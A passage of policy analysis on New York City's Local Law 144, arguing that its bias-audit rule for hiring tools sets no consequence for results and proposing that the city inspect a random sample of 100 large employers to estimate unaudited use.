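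A duty is easier to check when two people examining the same firm would reach the same answer. They would agree on whether an employer posted an audit this year, but could disagree on whether it managed its risks appropriately. Legislators may therefore be tempted to require only what is easy to count, as the consent banners showed. Local Law 144 is unusual because it requires a precise measurement but attaches no consequence to the result, so an employer can satisfy an inspector while its ratio stays at 0.70. A pass mark would make the outcome checkable too, but it would encourage employers to adjust the number instead of the tool.

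Legislators most often leave out inspectors, perhaps because they cost money every year. New York could start with a random sample of 100 large employers, with DCWP asking each to show how it screens applicants. If 20 of them were using covered tools without an audit, the city could estimate the true share at 20%, give or take about eight percentage points. Nobody has that figure now, more than three years into the law.
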